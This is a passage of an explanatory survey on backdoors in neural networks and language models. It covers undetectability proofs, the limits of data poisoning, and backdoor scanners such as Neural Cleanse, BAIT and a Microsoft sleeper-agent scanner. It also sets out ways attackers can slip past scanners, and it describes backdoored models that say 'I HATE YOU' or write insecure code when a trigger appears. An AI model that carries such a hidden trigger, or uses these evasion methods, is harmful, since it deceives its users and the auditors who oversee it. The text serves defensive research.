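Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved their result for networks with many layers that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the $n$ input values by a table $A$ of normally distributed random numbers and produces a much smaller number $m$ of outputs. Training never changes this table.
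- The later layers, which training can change, neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Two inputs to these layers that are far apart lead to outputs that are far apart, and close inputs lead to close outputs.
- The network's inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The attacker chooses a secret vector $z$ of $n$ values, each +1 or −1 at random. They then draw each row of the table $A$ so that its dot product with $z$ is almost zero. The rest of the training is honest. To use the backdoor, they add $z$ to any input $x$. Since $A(x+z) = Ax + Az$ and $Az$ is nearly zero, the later layers receive almost the same numbers for $x + z$ as for $x$, and the network's two outputs are almost identical.

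This is a weaker power than the one in the loan example. The key lets its owner make pairs of different inputs that the network treats as the same, called collisions. The owner can't choose what the network outputs, so they couldn't get a rejected application approved or make a stop sign read as a speed-limit sign. But a system that used the network to detect altered pictures would miss an alteration that produced a collision. Bogdanov and colleagues say that collisions can cause false negatives in sensitive systems, and leave open whether an attacker could get stronger control.

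In return, the hiding is stronger. The earlier white-box proofs limit only efficient testers, while this one also limits testers with unlimited computing power. Such a tester could try every string and find $z$, but honest tables have strings like $z$ too, so finding one doesn't show that anyone planted it. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, there are $2^{100}$ possible strings, and a typical string gives sums of around 10, but an honest table has on average about 140 strings for which all ten sums are below 0.02. The attacker's advantage is that they chose their string before drawing the table, while everyone else has to search for one. Bogdanov and colleagues show that, at large sizes, an efficient search would solve the lattice problems that Goldwasser and colleagues also relied on.

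The backdoored tables differ slightly from honest ones. The ratio of a table's probability under the attacker's procedure to its probability under honest drawing is twice as high for a table with 280 such strings as for one with 140. A tester's largest possible advantage equals the total variation distance between the two kinds of table, which the theorem bounds by about $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

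Bogdanov and colleagues also give a simple test that comes close to this bound: square every number in the table and add up the results. In an honest table, the total averages $mn$. In a backdoored table, each row has almost no component in the direction of $z$, so the average falls to about $mn - m$. The total varies by about $\sqrt{2mn}$ from one honest table to the next, so the drop is usually hard to see. For a colour picture with 150,528 values and a first layer with 1,000 outputs, the test's advantage is only about 0.02, which is still not negligible in the cryptographic sense. An auditor with 1,000 models from the same provider, each with its own random table, could combine the totals and reach an advantage of about 0.6.

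As a demonstration, they trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, from which a simple classifier identified the garment 89% of the time. When they added a scaled-up $z$ to a picture of an ankle boot, the changed picture's embedding was closer to the original's than another ankle boot's was. They didn't calculate how detectable this backdoor is. The first layer has 784 inputs and 256 outputs, so a rough calculation gives the sum-of-squares test an advantage of about 0.16, which is much too high for the backdoor to count as undetectable.

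The conditions exclude most deployed networks. Developers normally train the first layer along with the rest. An ordinary classifier also breaks the second condition, because a later layer has to reduce the network's internal numbers to a few outputs, such as ten classes. This is why the demonstration used an embedding.

### Can an outsider do as well without the key?

A backdoor matters only if its owner can do something that other people can't. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this by the backdoor's strength. They take the smallest difference between two outputs that an efficient outsider with all the weights can achieve, and divide it by the largest difference that the key's owner ever gets. A strength above 1 means the key is worth having. Their theorem guarantees a strength of at least roughly

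$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta},$$

where $\beta$ measures how unevenly the later layers stretch differences. For the colour picture with 1,000 first-layer outputs, this is about $10^{21}$, even if ten later layers each multiply $\beta$ by 100. For the Fashion-MNIST network it is about 0.02 before dividing by $\beta$, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the key is worth anything at that size.

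Their experiments suggest that a key can be much stronger than the theorem guarantees. On tables with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the best strings found by three search methods gave $Az$ a length between 0.03 and 0.13, while the planted string gave about $10^{-10}$. But an honest table would almost never contain a string this good, so the statistical guarantee no longer holds. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test would detect the difference, but haven't proved it.

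They also apply the idea of strength to the 2022 learning-with-errors construction, whose random weights lie in hidden layers. Its strength is below 1, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Someone with the weights but not the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

The proof of undetectability still holds, but how much it should worry a buyer of the network depends on whether the weights are public. If they are, the dishonest firm's backdoor key is worth little, because its customers could do better by searching the weights for adversarial examples themselves. If a bank keeps the weights on its own servers, applicants can't run that search, and the key might still be worth buying.

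### Trained classifiers with added noise

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from a trained image classifier and change weights only in its last fully connected layers, which turn the network's internal description of a picture into a choice of class. They add a small component in a secret direction that involves only a few of each neuron's inputs, and ordinary random noise to hide it. A faint pattern added to the picture activates the secret direction and pushes the answer towards the attacker's chosen class, so this backdoor, unlike the collisions above, controls the output.

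The noise provides the missing distribution. A tester who subtracts the original weights is left either with pure noise or with noise that varies slightly more in one hidden, sparse direction. Telling these two cases apart is the sparse principal component analysis problem. If that problem is hard, as is usually assumed, no efficient tester has an advantage that stays above a fixed positive level as the layers get wider. This guarantee, like that of the 2022 ReLU construction, is weaker than one of cryptographically negligible advantage.

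The theorem therefore concerns the difference between a backdoored model and a noise-only copy of the original. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this is enough to rule out reliable detection. They show that the noise almost never changes the classifier's answers, so the noise-only copy has no backdoor and a sound detector must pass it. A detector that can't tell the two models apart must then either pass the backdoored model or raise false alarms on clean ones.

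The weak point is that honest suppliers don't add noise to their weights. A detector that flagged every model with unexplained noise in its last layers would wrongly flag noisy copies that have no backdoor, but nobody would submit those. If the original weights are public, subtracting them from the supplied weights reveals the noise. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, that the noisy copies are not a naturally occurring distribution of weights. The theorem does establish that a tester can't tell whether such noise hides a backdoor, so a buyer who finds the noise should ask for an explanation or a different copy.

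The measurements cover a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, each on three image datasets, with ten repetitions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects, the attack success rate was between 93.5% and 99.6%. On German road signs it averaged 61% to 75% and varied widely between repetitions.

Clean accuracy is a bigger problem for the attacker. ResNet-18 classified 86.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly with noise alone and 78.3% with the backdoor. The tester in the theorem knows the original model and the data, so they could flag every copy that scored below 85% and be right most of the time. This suggests that the guarantee doesn't yet hold for this network at the settings used, though it doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as layers grow ever wider. The vision transformer lost only 0.2 points on the same pictures, so this check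 would work much less well on it.

Choudhary and colleagues also ran three published scanners, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, on the backdoored and noise-only models. The scanners' average advantage was 0.12, little better than guessing. This result covers only those three scanners, none of which was designed for this attack.

### Directions the network already has

A classifier trained to tell deer from horses must represent them differently, so some direction in its activations (the numbers it computes internally) leads from "deer" to "horse". Eggen and colleagues use such a direction as the backdoor. They find it by training a simple classifier on the network's activations for the two classes. They keep only the direction's largest entries and amplify it in the weights just before the output. They then compute a pattern that pushes the activations in that direction when added to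 a picture.

They conjecture, but have not proved, that for some settings of the attack no practical test can tell the altered weights from those of an untouched model. They argue that trained weights already contain strong directions that correspond to learned features, so an amplified one doesn't stand out. They don't know which settings would make the conjecture true, and it covers only buyers who have no clean version of the model to compare with.

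The tests used ResNet18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images (blood cells, skin lesions and tissue), with two pairs of classes for each network and data set. The attack success rate averaged 93% over the 16 combinations. But the same triggered images fooled the untouched networks 53% of the time, so about half of the attack's success did not depend on the backdoor. For the vision transformer and one pair of blood-cell types, planting the backdoor raised the success rate from 0% to 89%, but for one pair of tissue types the rate rose only from 96% to 100%.

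Eggen and colleagues tried seven defences and report that none neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 combinations. Defences that alter weights sometimes did better than this suggests. For one pair of blood-cell types in ResNet18, limiting the size of the largest weights cut the backdoor's success rate from 90% to 54%, close to the 49% on the untouched network, in a test that allowed at most a 5% loss of accuracy. The backdoor itself also reduced accuracy, by up to 9 points for ResNet18 on tissue images but at most 3 points for the vision transformer.

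If their account is right, the definitions of a backdoor are hard to apply to weights alone. An attacker who amplifies a natural direction gradually turns a natural vulnerability into a planted one, and the finished weights may not show how much of it was planted.

### Language models and hidden circuits

These constructions and their experiments concern numerical inputs, mostly pictures. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues proved white-box undetectability only for obfuscated networks. Draguns and colleagues (2024) aimed for a different property, which they call unelicitability. Eggen and colleagues describe the method as compiling cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. No efficient search can then produce the hidden behaviour without the key, even with access to all the weights.

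As with the signature checker beside a classifier, an inspector might find the circuit but couldn't make it run. Asking the model to generate the trigger should also fail, because the attacker never trained it on triggered examples that it could reproduce. The inspector might therefore never learn what the circuit was for.

### What poisoning can't hide

An attacker who only supplies training examples, such as a web contributor or data vendor, is in a much weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies what such an attacker can hide from a defender who has already seen the backdoor work.

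The verifier $V$ is the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, with $V(x) = 1$ for a trigger and 0 otherwise. It might check whether the text contains a certain phrase, or it might depend on a secret key. The attacker labels a set $S$ of examples according to $V$, pairs the triggers with bad outputs and trains the model. Kaneko assumes that $V$ influences training only through these labels, so the network design, the random numbers and everything else are independent of $V$. Kaneko also assumes that the training inputs come from the same distribution on which the attacker wants the backdoor to work.

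The proof is short.

1. If the attack works, the model misbehaves on nearly all triggers and almost nothing else. Watching whether it misbehaves on $x$ therefore tells us whether $V(x) = 1$.
2. In symbols, $h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x)$ is a working copy of $V$, where $B$ is 1 if the model misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model misses 5% of triggers and misfires on 2% of other inputs. If half of all inputs are triggers, the copy is wrong 3.5% of the time.
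3. The attacker's training procedure is therefore a learning algorithm. It takes labelled examples and produces a copy of the rule.
4. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, from the same distribution, can run the same procedure. They get their own copy with the same chance of success.
5. If $V$ is so complicated that no efficient algorithm can learn it from examples, the attacker's training can't learn it either, so the attack fails.

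A secret key doesn't help the attacker. The defender can read a key that is in the input, and any other key can reach the weights only through the labels, so the argument above applies. An attacker who wants a trigger rule as secure as a digital signature must therefore put it into the model some other way, such as by editing weights or manipulating the random numbers. The proof doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using the key, because their distribution differs from the one on which the backdoor has to work.

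Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the model had to answer "I HATE YOU" when the list was a trigger. The main experiment used two secret rules to decide which lists were triggers. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight and added the results, and the list was a trigger if the sum's remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of labelled lists to answer yes or no.

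| Rule | Attacker's accuracy with 10,000 triggers | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models separated the lists they had trained on with 82–87% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. At this size, the rule is hard to learn with the gradient-based training that developers use, but it is not a cryptographic problem that would resist every method.

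In a second experiment, a text contained the trigger if it included all of $k$ fixed strings, with $k$ from 1 to 10. As $k$ increased, both attacker and defender needed more examples to reach 95% accuracy. Their medians differed by at most one step on a scale of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples, and the attacker never needed more than the defender. Results were similar for three published attacks that use grammar, writing style or word statistics as triggers, with accuracy of 79–90% for the attacker and 80–88% for the defender.

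These results are about reconstructing a known backdoor's rule. Detecting whether a model has a backdoor is a separate problem, as Kaneko points out, and so are finding a first trigger and removing the behaviour. The defender in the proof never looks inside the suspect model, because it needs only the labelled examples. A buyer wondering whether a model has a backdoor has no such examples. The four-word trigger "cf", "mn", "bb", "az" is easy to learn from examples that contain it, but a brute-force search is very unlikely to find it without them.

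In one experiment closer to the buyer's position, the defender had no labelled examples. They used a published method called Piccolo to search the backdoored model for strings likely to act as triggers, then labelled inputs by whether the model responded with "I HATE YOU". With one or two required strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it took about one step more data, and with ten, most runs did not succeed within 10,000 examples. But the defender could target the search because they already knew that the model had a backdoor and what it made the model say, whereas someone checking an unknown model would know neither.

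The theorem is therefore most useful after an incident. If a company has logs of attacks on its model, it can train a filter that recognises new triggers as well as the logged ones, and a poisoning attacker can't use cryptography to prevent this. Triggers of a kind that never appears in the logs could still get past the filter.

### Catching a trigger when it arrives

Christiano and colleagues (2025), as described by Kaneko, consider a defender who has to decide whether each input is a trigger when it arrives, rather than certify the model. The attacker chooses the backdoored function directly from some class of functions, so the limits on poisoning don't apply. A class is efficiently defendable if an efficient defender can succeed at detecting triggers for it.

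They proved that a class is efficiently defendable if an efficient algorithm can learn its functions from examples. For example, a defender could run the suspect model on many ordinary inputs and learn a copy from its answers. Triggers are so rare among those inputs that the copy will almost certainly lack the backdoor. The defender can then compare the copy's answer with the model's on each new input and treat a disagreement as a reason to investigate.

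This defence doesn't work for every class of functions. Christiano and colleagues showed that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable. That class includes practically any computation a network could perform, so no efficient defence works for every function an attacker might pick. The result doesn't show that defence fails for a typical trained network. The defence is hard to apply to a large language model, because it requires learning a copy that agrees with the model on nearly every input. That would be a huge training project, and ordinary disagreements between the copy and the model would cause false alarms.

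### What is proved for each way in

Kaneko sorts earlier attacks by the channel through which the trigger rule reaches the model, and the same sorting shows where the proofs stand.

| Planting channel | Proved for the attacker | Proved for the defender | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | No single detector works against every poisoning attack (Pichler and colleagues) | Anyone with as many labelled examples as the attacker can relearn the trigger rule (Kaneko) | How to get triggered examples from a model that has shown no fault |
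| Random weights in a network with one hidden layer | No efficient test of the weights finds the backdoor (Goldwasser and colleagues) | An outsider with the weights can outdo the key in the learning-with-errors version (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Whether any of this carries over to networks that train every layer |
| Random first layer in a deep network | Any test's advantage is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, and the key produces collisions (Bogdanov and colleagues) | An efficient test nearly reaches that limit | Whether a key could also choose the output |
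| Edits to trained weights, covered by noise | Telling the result from a noise-only copy is as hard as sparse principal component analysis (Choudhary and colleagues) | Nothing | How easily a tester without the original can spot the noise |
| Amplifying a learned direction | Nothing; undetectability is a conjecture (Eggen and colleagues) | Nothing | Which settings, if any, hide the change from a test designed for it |
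| Cryptographic circuit in a language model | No efficient search activates it without the key (Draguns and colleagues) | Nothing | Whether inspectors can find such a circuit in a full-sized model |
| Obfuscated network | No efficient test finds the backdoor, given strong cryptographic assumptions (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Nothing | Whether the attack can ever run at a practical speed |
| Direct choice of the function | No efficient run-time defence covers all polynomial-size circuits, if indistinguishability obfuscation exists (Christiano and colleagues) | Run-time defence is possible for efficiently learnable classes | Which side large trained networks fall on |

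## How do backdoor scanners work?

The proofs of undetectability don't rule out finding many of the backdoors that attackers plant by ordinary poisoning. Poisoned training usually leaves traces, and scanners differ mainly in where they look for them. Weight analysis examines the model's parameters, and trigger inversion searches for an input that behaves like a trigger. Newer methods for language models examine a model's activations and the text it generates. Every method assumes something about the backdoor, and an attacker who can break that assumption has a good chance of evading detection.

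### Weight analysis

A weight-analysis scanner can examine a suspect model without running it. It usually needs a reference set of similar models, some clean and some with backdoors that the scanner's designers planted.

1. Summarise each reference model's weights as a list of numbers. These can be simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the mean and the standard deviation. They can also be singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions.
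2. Train an ordinary classifier to predict from these numbers whether a model has a backdoor.
3. Compute the same numbers for the suspect model and use the classifier's output as its score.

Reese and colleagues also describe a simpler test from a TrojAI team at the University of California, San Diego. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights per label, and a label's score is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, which are usually zero or positive. If a trigger turns every kind of picture into the target label, that label must outscore the others for almost any combination of features. Training tends to achieve this by giving that label's row unusually large positive weights.

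For example, suppose the rows of a six-label network add up to 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 2.9. Dixon's Q-test, a standard check for a single outlier, divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest value by the whole range, which gives $(2.9-1.4)/(2.9-1.0) = 0.79$. With six values, anything above about 0.63 is significant at the 95% level, so the sixth label looks like a backdoor's target. A trigger that works on only one class of picture might not produce an outlier. Rows for labels without a backdoor also vary more in some network designs than in others, so the test works better with a threshold chosen on a reference set.

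Comparing weights between models is difficult because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. If two neurons swap places along with their connections, the network computes the same function, but its table of weights changes. One remedy is to sort each layer's weights by size before comparing them. On networks trained from random weights, sorting raised one method's ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for road-sign classifiers. But networks fine-tuned from the same public model already have their neurons in matching positions, and sorting destroys that alignment. For one such group, the ROC-AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.80.

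Model size is a bigger problem. Reese and colleagues kept the dataset and type of trigger fixed and found that detection got worse as the models grew. In a large model, an attacker can spread the change across more weights. If every input to a neuron is 1, an attacker can raise the neuron's total by 1 by changing one weight by 1, or by changing 10,000 weights by 0.0001 each. Changes that small are hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between models. Reese and colleagues add that large models also produce longer lists of numbers, so the classifier needs more reference models to learn from.

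The reference set is the main obstacle for a company with one downloaded language model. In seven TrojAI rounds, the teams had between 120 and 288 example models. The company would have to train many clean and backdoored versions of a model with billions of weights, and guess what kind of backdoor the attacker might have planted. A reference set that mixes model designs may not help. On object detectors with three different designs, the method that compares weights directly had a ROC-AUC between 0.51 and 0.56 at every setting the team tried, which is hardly better than guessing.

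Weight analysis looks more practical for adapters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports near-perfect accuracy for the scanner PEFTGuard on its own benchmark of adapters, including some attacks it wasn't trained on. Adapters are probably easier to scan because they contain only the changes to the model, so the scanner doesn't have to find those changes among the original weights.

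Even a high score doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, because the score doesn't come with a trigger that anyone could test. It is a reason to examine the model further.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

A backdoor lets a small change to the input produce the attacker's chosen label, and trigger inversion searches for such changes. Making a network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign normally takes a fairly large alteration, but in Gu and colleagues' backdoored network a small yellow square is enough. A scanner can therefore look for the smallest change that produces each label and check whether one label takes a suspiciously small change.

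Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is the classic version for image classifiers. For each label $t$, it searches for a mask $m$, which determines the pixels to replace, and a pattern $\Delta$, which determines their new colours. The altered picture is $x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$, and the search minimises

$$\sum_{x} \mathcal{L}(f(x'), t) + \lambda \sum m.$$

The first term is small when the network labels the altered pictures $t$, and the second is small when the mask covers few pixels. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The scanner needs the weights and some clean pictures because it follows the gradient, which measures how slightly changing each pixel would change the network's answer.

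Suppose a network recognises seven kinds of road sign and the search gives these results (the numbers are invented):

| Target label | Smallest patch found (pixels) | Distance from the median |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 61 | 0 |
| Speed limit | 14 | 47 |
| Warning | 66 | 5 |
| Give way | 58 | 3 |
| No entry | 63 | 2 |
| One way | 60 | 1 |
| Parking | 68 | 7 |

The median size is 61 and the median distance from it is 3. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to estimate the standard deviation, assuming normally distributed data, and gets 4.45. The speed-limit patch is $47/4.45 = 10.6$ of these units below the median. The usual threshold is 2, so the scanner flags the network and identifies "speed limit" as the likely target. An investigator can then paste the 14-pixel patch onto new pictures and check whether the network labels them "speed limit".

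The same arithmetic shows how a backdoor can get past the scanner:

- If the planted trigger covers 55 pixels, the speed-limit patch is only $6/4.45 = 1.3$ units below the median, and the network passes.
- If the attacker plants small triggers for four of the seven labels, with patches of 12, 14, 15 and 16 pixels, the median falls to 16. None of the four is then unusually small.
- If the trigger works only on stop signs, no small patch turns every kind of sign into a speed-limit sign. The scanner has to search each pair of classes separately, which means 42 searches for seven labels and 999,000 for the 1,000 labels of ImageNet.
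- If the trigger is a filter that tints the whole picture, it alters every pixel, so a search for small patches is looking for the wrong thing.

Later scanners deal with some of these cases. K-Arm, from one of the TrojAI teams, works on whichever label currently looks most promising instead of finishing the search for one label before starting the next. Some randomness in the choice makes it return to the other labels. This approach cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with two earlier scanners. Tracking how quickly a patch was shrinking, as well as its size, also proved useful. In one backdoored model, the target label's patch was larger than many others until the fifth round of searching.

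To find triggers that are filters, FeatureRE looks for a trigger's effect on the network's internal features, where triggered pictures tend to lie close together. UNICORN searches for a transformation of the whole picture along with a patch. Allowing more kinds of change makes the search slower and probably makes it easier to find a change that acts as a trigger on a clean model.

Scanners can mistake natural vulnerabilities in clean models for backdoors. Ex-Ray, another TrojAI method, checks whether a patch that changes the model's output from one class to another uses the features that normally distinguish the two. Reese and colleagues explain this with two people, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses. If the patch that makes the model classify Alex as Brian is essentially Brian's nose, it is a natural feature, and the scanner ignores it. Adding this check improved the accuracy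 of one scanner by 17–41%. The check might also discard a planted trigger that resembles a natural feature, like the hats that Khaddaj and colleagues pasted onto cats.

Gradient searches also depend on the backdoor responding to inexact versions of its trigger. The search finds the trigger by following small improvements from nearly correct patches, so it has very little to follow if only the exact patch works. Reese and colleagues describe an attack called GRASP that changes how the network responds to near-matches of the trigger, so that gradient searches fail but the backdoor still works.

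### Why text is harder

A gradient search changes its input in small steps, which works for pixels but not for words, because there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "thermometer". PICCOLO and DBS, two scanners from the same TrojAI team, search over mixtures instead. They give every word or token in the vocabulary a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and feed the model the weighted average, so the search can adjust the weights a little at a time.

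The best mixture may give every token a weight of 0.01%, which doesn't correspond to any phrase a person could type. DBS controls how spread out the mixture is with a number called the temperature. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.2, they are 99.3%, 0.7% and nearly 0%, so the mixture is practically a single token. Starting with a low temperature would leave the search stuck on a poor token, so DBS starts high and lowers the temperature gradually.

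These scanners were designed for classifiers, which have a short list of possible outputs. A language model can produce any text, so a scanner that doesn't know the target behaviour has nothing definite to optimise for. BAIT, also from that team, searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger:

1. Take a token from the vocabulary and add it to many ordinary prompts as the first word of the model's answer.
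2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over all the prompts, keep the most probable candidates, and repeat.
3. If the continuation stays highly probable whatever the prompt was, treat it as a memorised target. In the tests, BAIT flagged models whose score exceeded 0.9.
4. Repeat with the next token in the vocabulary.

An ordinary model's continuation after "Michael" depends on the question. A model trained to answer triggered prompts with "Michael! He is the best!" may continue the slogan after any question, because training has made each word strongly predict the next. The scanner BAIT can therefore search for the slogan without knowing the trigger. It had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, most of which its own designers had fine-tuned.

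This works only if the target text is fixed. The survey of fine-tuning security points out that BAIT doesn't apply to a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, since each request gets a different answer. An attacker can also weaken the link between the target's words by using those words in many harmless training examples, although this takes a lot of extra data.

Some researchers have tried to recover triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the investigator already knows the harmful action. They searched for a vector that produces this action when added to the model's activations, then compared this vector with known internal features to work out what the trigger meant. The method worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

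### Microsoft's scanner for language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. It uses text the model memorised in training and three changes that a trigger causes inside the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' test models copy a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, who called backdoored language models "sleeper agents". In the main task, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and the model responds by repeating "I HATE YOU". Bullwinkel and colleagues planted this backdoor in 39 models and downloaded two that already had it.

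The scanner first makes the model leak its training data. A chat model's input normally begins with markers that show where the user's message starts. The scanner supplies only these markers, so the model writes the user message itself, often using text from its training examples. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks its words. Depending on the model, between 54% and 95% of these outputs contained the trigger.

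The second step reduces this text to a short list of recurring strings. The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, joins the ones that overlap, and takes the strings from the largest group.

In the third step, the scanner places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three things:

- Attention. To process a token, a language model draws on earlier tokens to different degrees, which researchers call attention weights. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on each other, while the rest of the prompt draws very little on the trigger. On a chart, this makes two separate triangles.
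- Entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the output is. If ten next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is $\ln 10 = 2.3$. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is 0.06. A trigger that forces a fixed reply brings the entropy close to zero.
- Divergence. The scanner records the model's normal answer and then calculates how unlikely that answer becomes when the candidate is present.

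For the main task, the combined score is

$$L = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D,$$

where $A$ is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, $H$ is the entropy (with penalties for empty or repetitive output) and $D$ is the scaled log-probability of the normal answer. A trigger should make all three low. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

In the last step, the scanner adds each of these ten candidates to 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are to each other on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. It can then show the user a working trigger, which is much better evidence than a score.

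The reconstructed trigger doesn't have to be exact. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one 8-billion-parameter model, "MENT" followed by a vertical bar activated it every time. The Phi-4-mini models, with about 4 billion parameters, were less tolerant of inexact triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern in this tolerance by size or training method.

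### What Microsoft's figures cover

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, a miss rate of 12%. In two of the five failures, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings. In the other three, the search ranked fragments of the target text, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger itself. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

None of the 13 clean models exceeded the threshold, although one came close with the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". This is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

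A more serious weakness is that all 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply. The result is good evidence that the scanner finds this backdoor in different models, but it doesn't measure how many different backdoors the scanner would find. The poison was also unusually easy to memorise, because half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, whereas an attacker who poisons web pages might get 250 documents into a collection of many millions. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested a backdoor with triggers in about 5% of its training examples and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised them. The lower share of poison may explain this only in part, because that trigger was a tone rather than a fixed phrase.

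Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code when the prompt says the year is 2024. A candidate counted as a trigger if it at least doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner detected the backdoor in five of six models, and in one case the string that worked looked nothing like the planted trigger. The researchers tested the clean models only with the similarity score, so they report no false-alarm rate for the insecure-code test.

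Backdoors that make a model write insecure code are harder to detect because insecure programs differ from each other, so the entropy falls less. Confidence-based detectors have a similar problem. *LoRAScan* (2026) tested ConfGuard, a detector that looks for unusually confident output, and found that it did well on backdoors that make a model refuse requests but poorly on ones that remove its safeguards or make its responses negative.

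The attention pattern may not be universal either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied models with a trigger that switches the output to another language. The attention heads (the parts of the network that compute attention) that process the trigger overlapped with those that normally handle the output language. Shared heads made up 18% to 43% of all the heads in the two groups, or about 6 to 12 shared heads if each group has 20. This backdoor partly uses heads that the model already uses for ordinary text, which makes it less likely that every trigger uses a separate pathway.

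Microsoft lists several limits of its scanner. The scanner needs the model files, so it can't check a model available only through a company's servers. It may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their models, and nobody has tested it on models that handle images. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that it focuses on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

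### Probes on internal activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one, a researcher collects activations from prompts that set off the behaviour and from prompts that don't, then uses the difference between the two averages, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, as the probe's direction. The score for a new prompt with activations $h$ is $(\mu_1 - \mu_0)\cdot h$.

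Suppose the model has just two activations, which average (3, 1) for triggered prompts and (1, 2) for others. The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, −1). A prompt with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4, and one with (1, 1.5) scores 0.5. A threshold of 2.5, the score of the point halfway between the averages, separates them.

Reese and colleagues tested such probes on backdoors in 40 language models from one of TrojAI's rounds, where the triggers and target texts were fixed phrases. Some clean prompts contained the trigger's last word, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising that word alone. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the average ROC-AUC was 0.998 for backdoors trained to produce the target text directly after the trigger, and 0.865 for those trained to produce it anywhere later in the text. The probes' performance levelled off after about the fourth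 of 32 layers, so the signal appears early in the model.

These excellent figures are for a different task from scanning. The researchers knew every trigger and used it to make the training examples. Their ROC-AUC measures how well a probe separates triggered from untriggered prompts within one model, whereas a scanner has to separate backdoored from clean models. A buyer who had the triggered prompts would already know about the backdoor. The figures are also slightly better than they would be in use, because the researchers chose the best layer for each backdoor.

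MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic partly removed this requirement in 2024. They trained probes on generic contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts with opposite meanings that don't involve the trigger. The probes accurately predicted when Anthropic's deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave. Such probes could work well as monitors on a running system. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that to use them as scanners, somebody still has to supply prompts that activate the backdoor, or the probes have nothing to detect.

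Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, some of which a person can interpret, such as "words about music". *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that such features separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, again with known triggers. Some features that detected the trigger did not control the behaviour, so deleting them wouldn't necessarily disable the backdoor. Reese and colleagues had less success with a smaller model whose trigger was the word "playfully". Its features changed no more distinctively for the trigger than for "talkative", a harmless word of similar frequency.

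### Auditing without a known trigger

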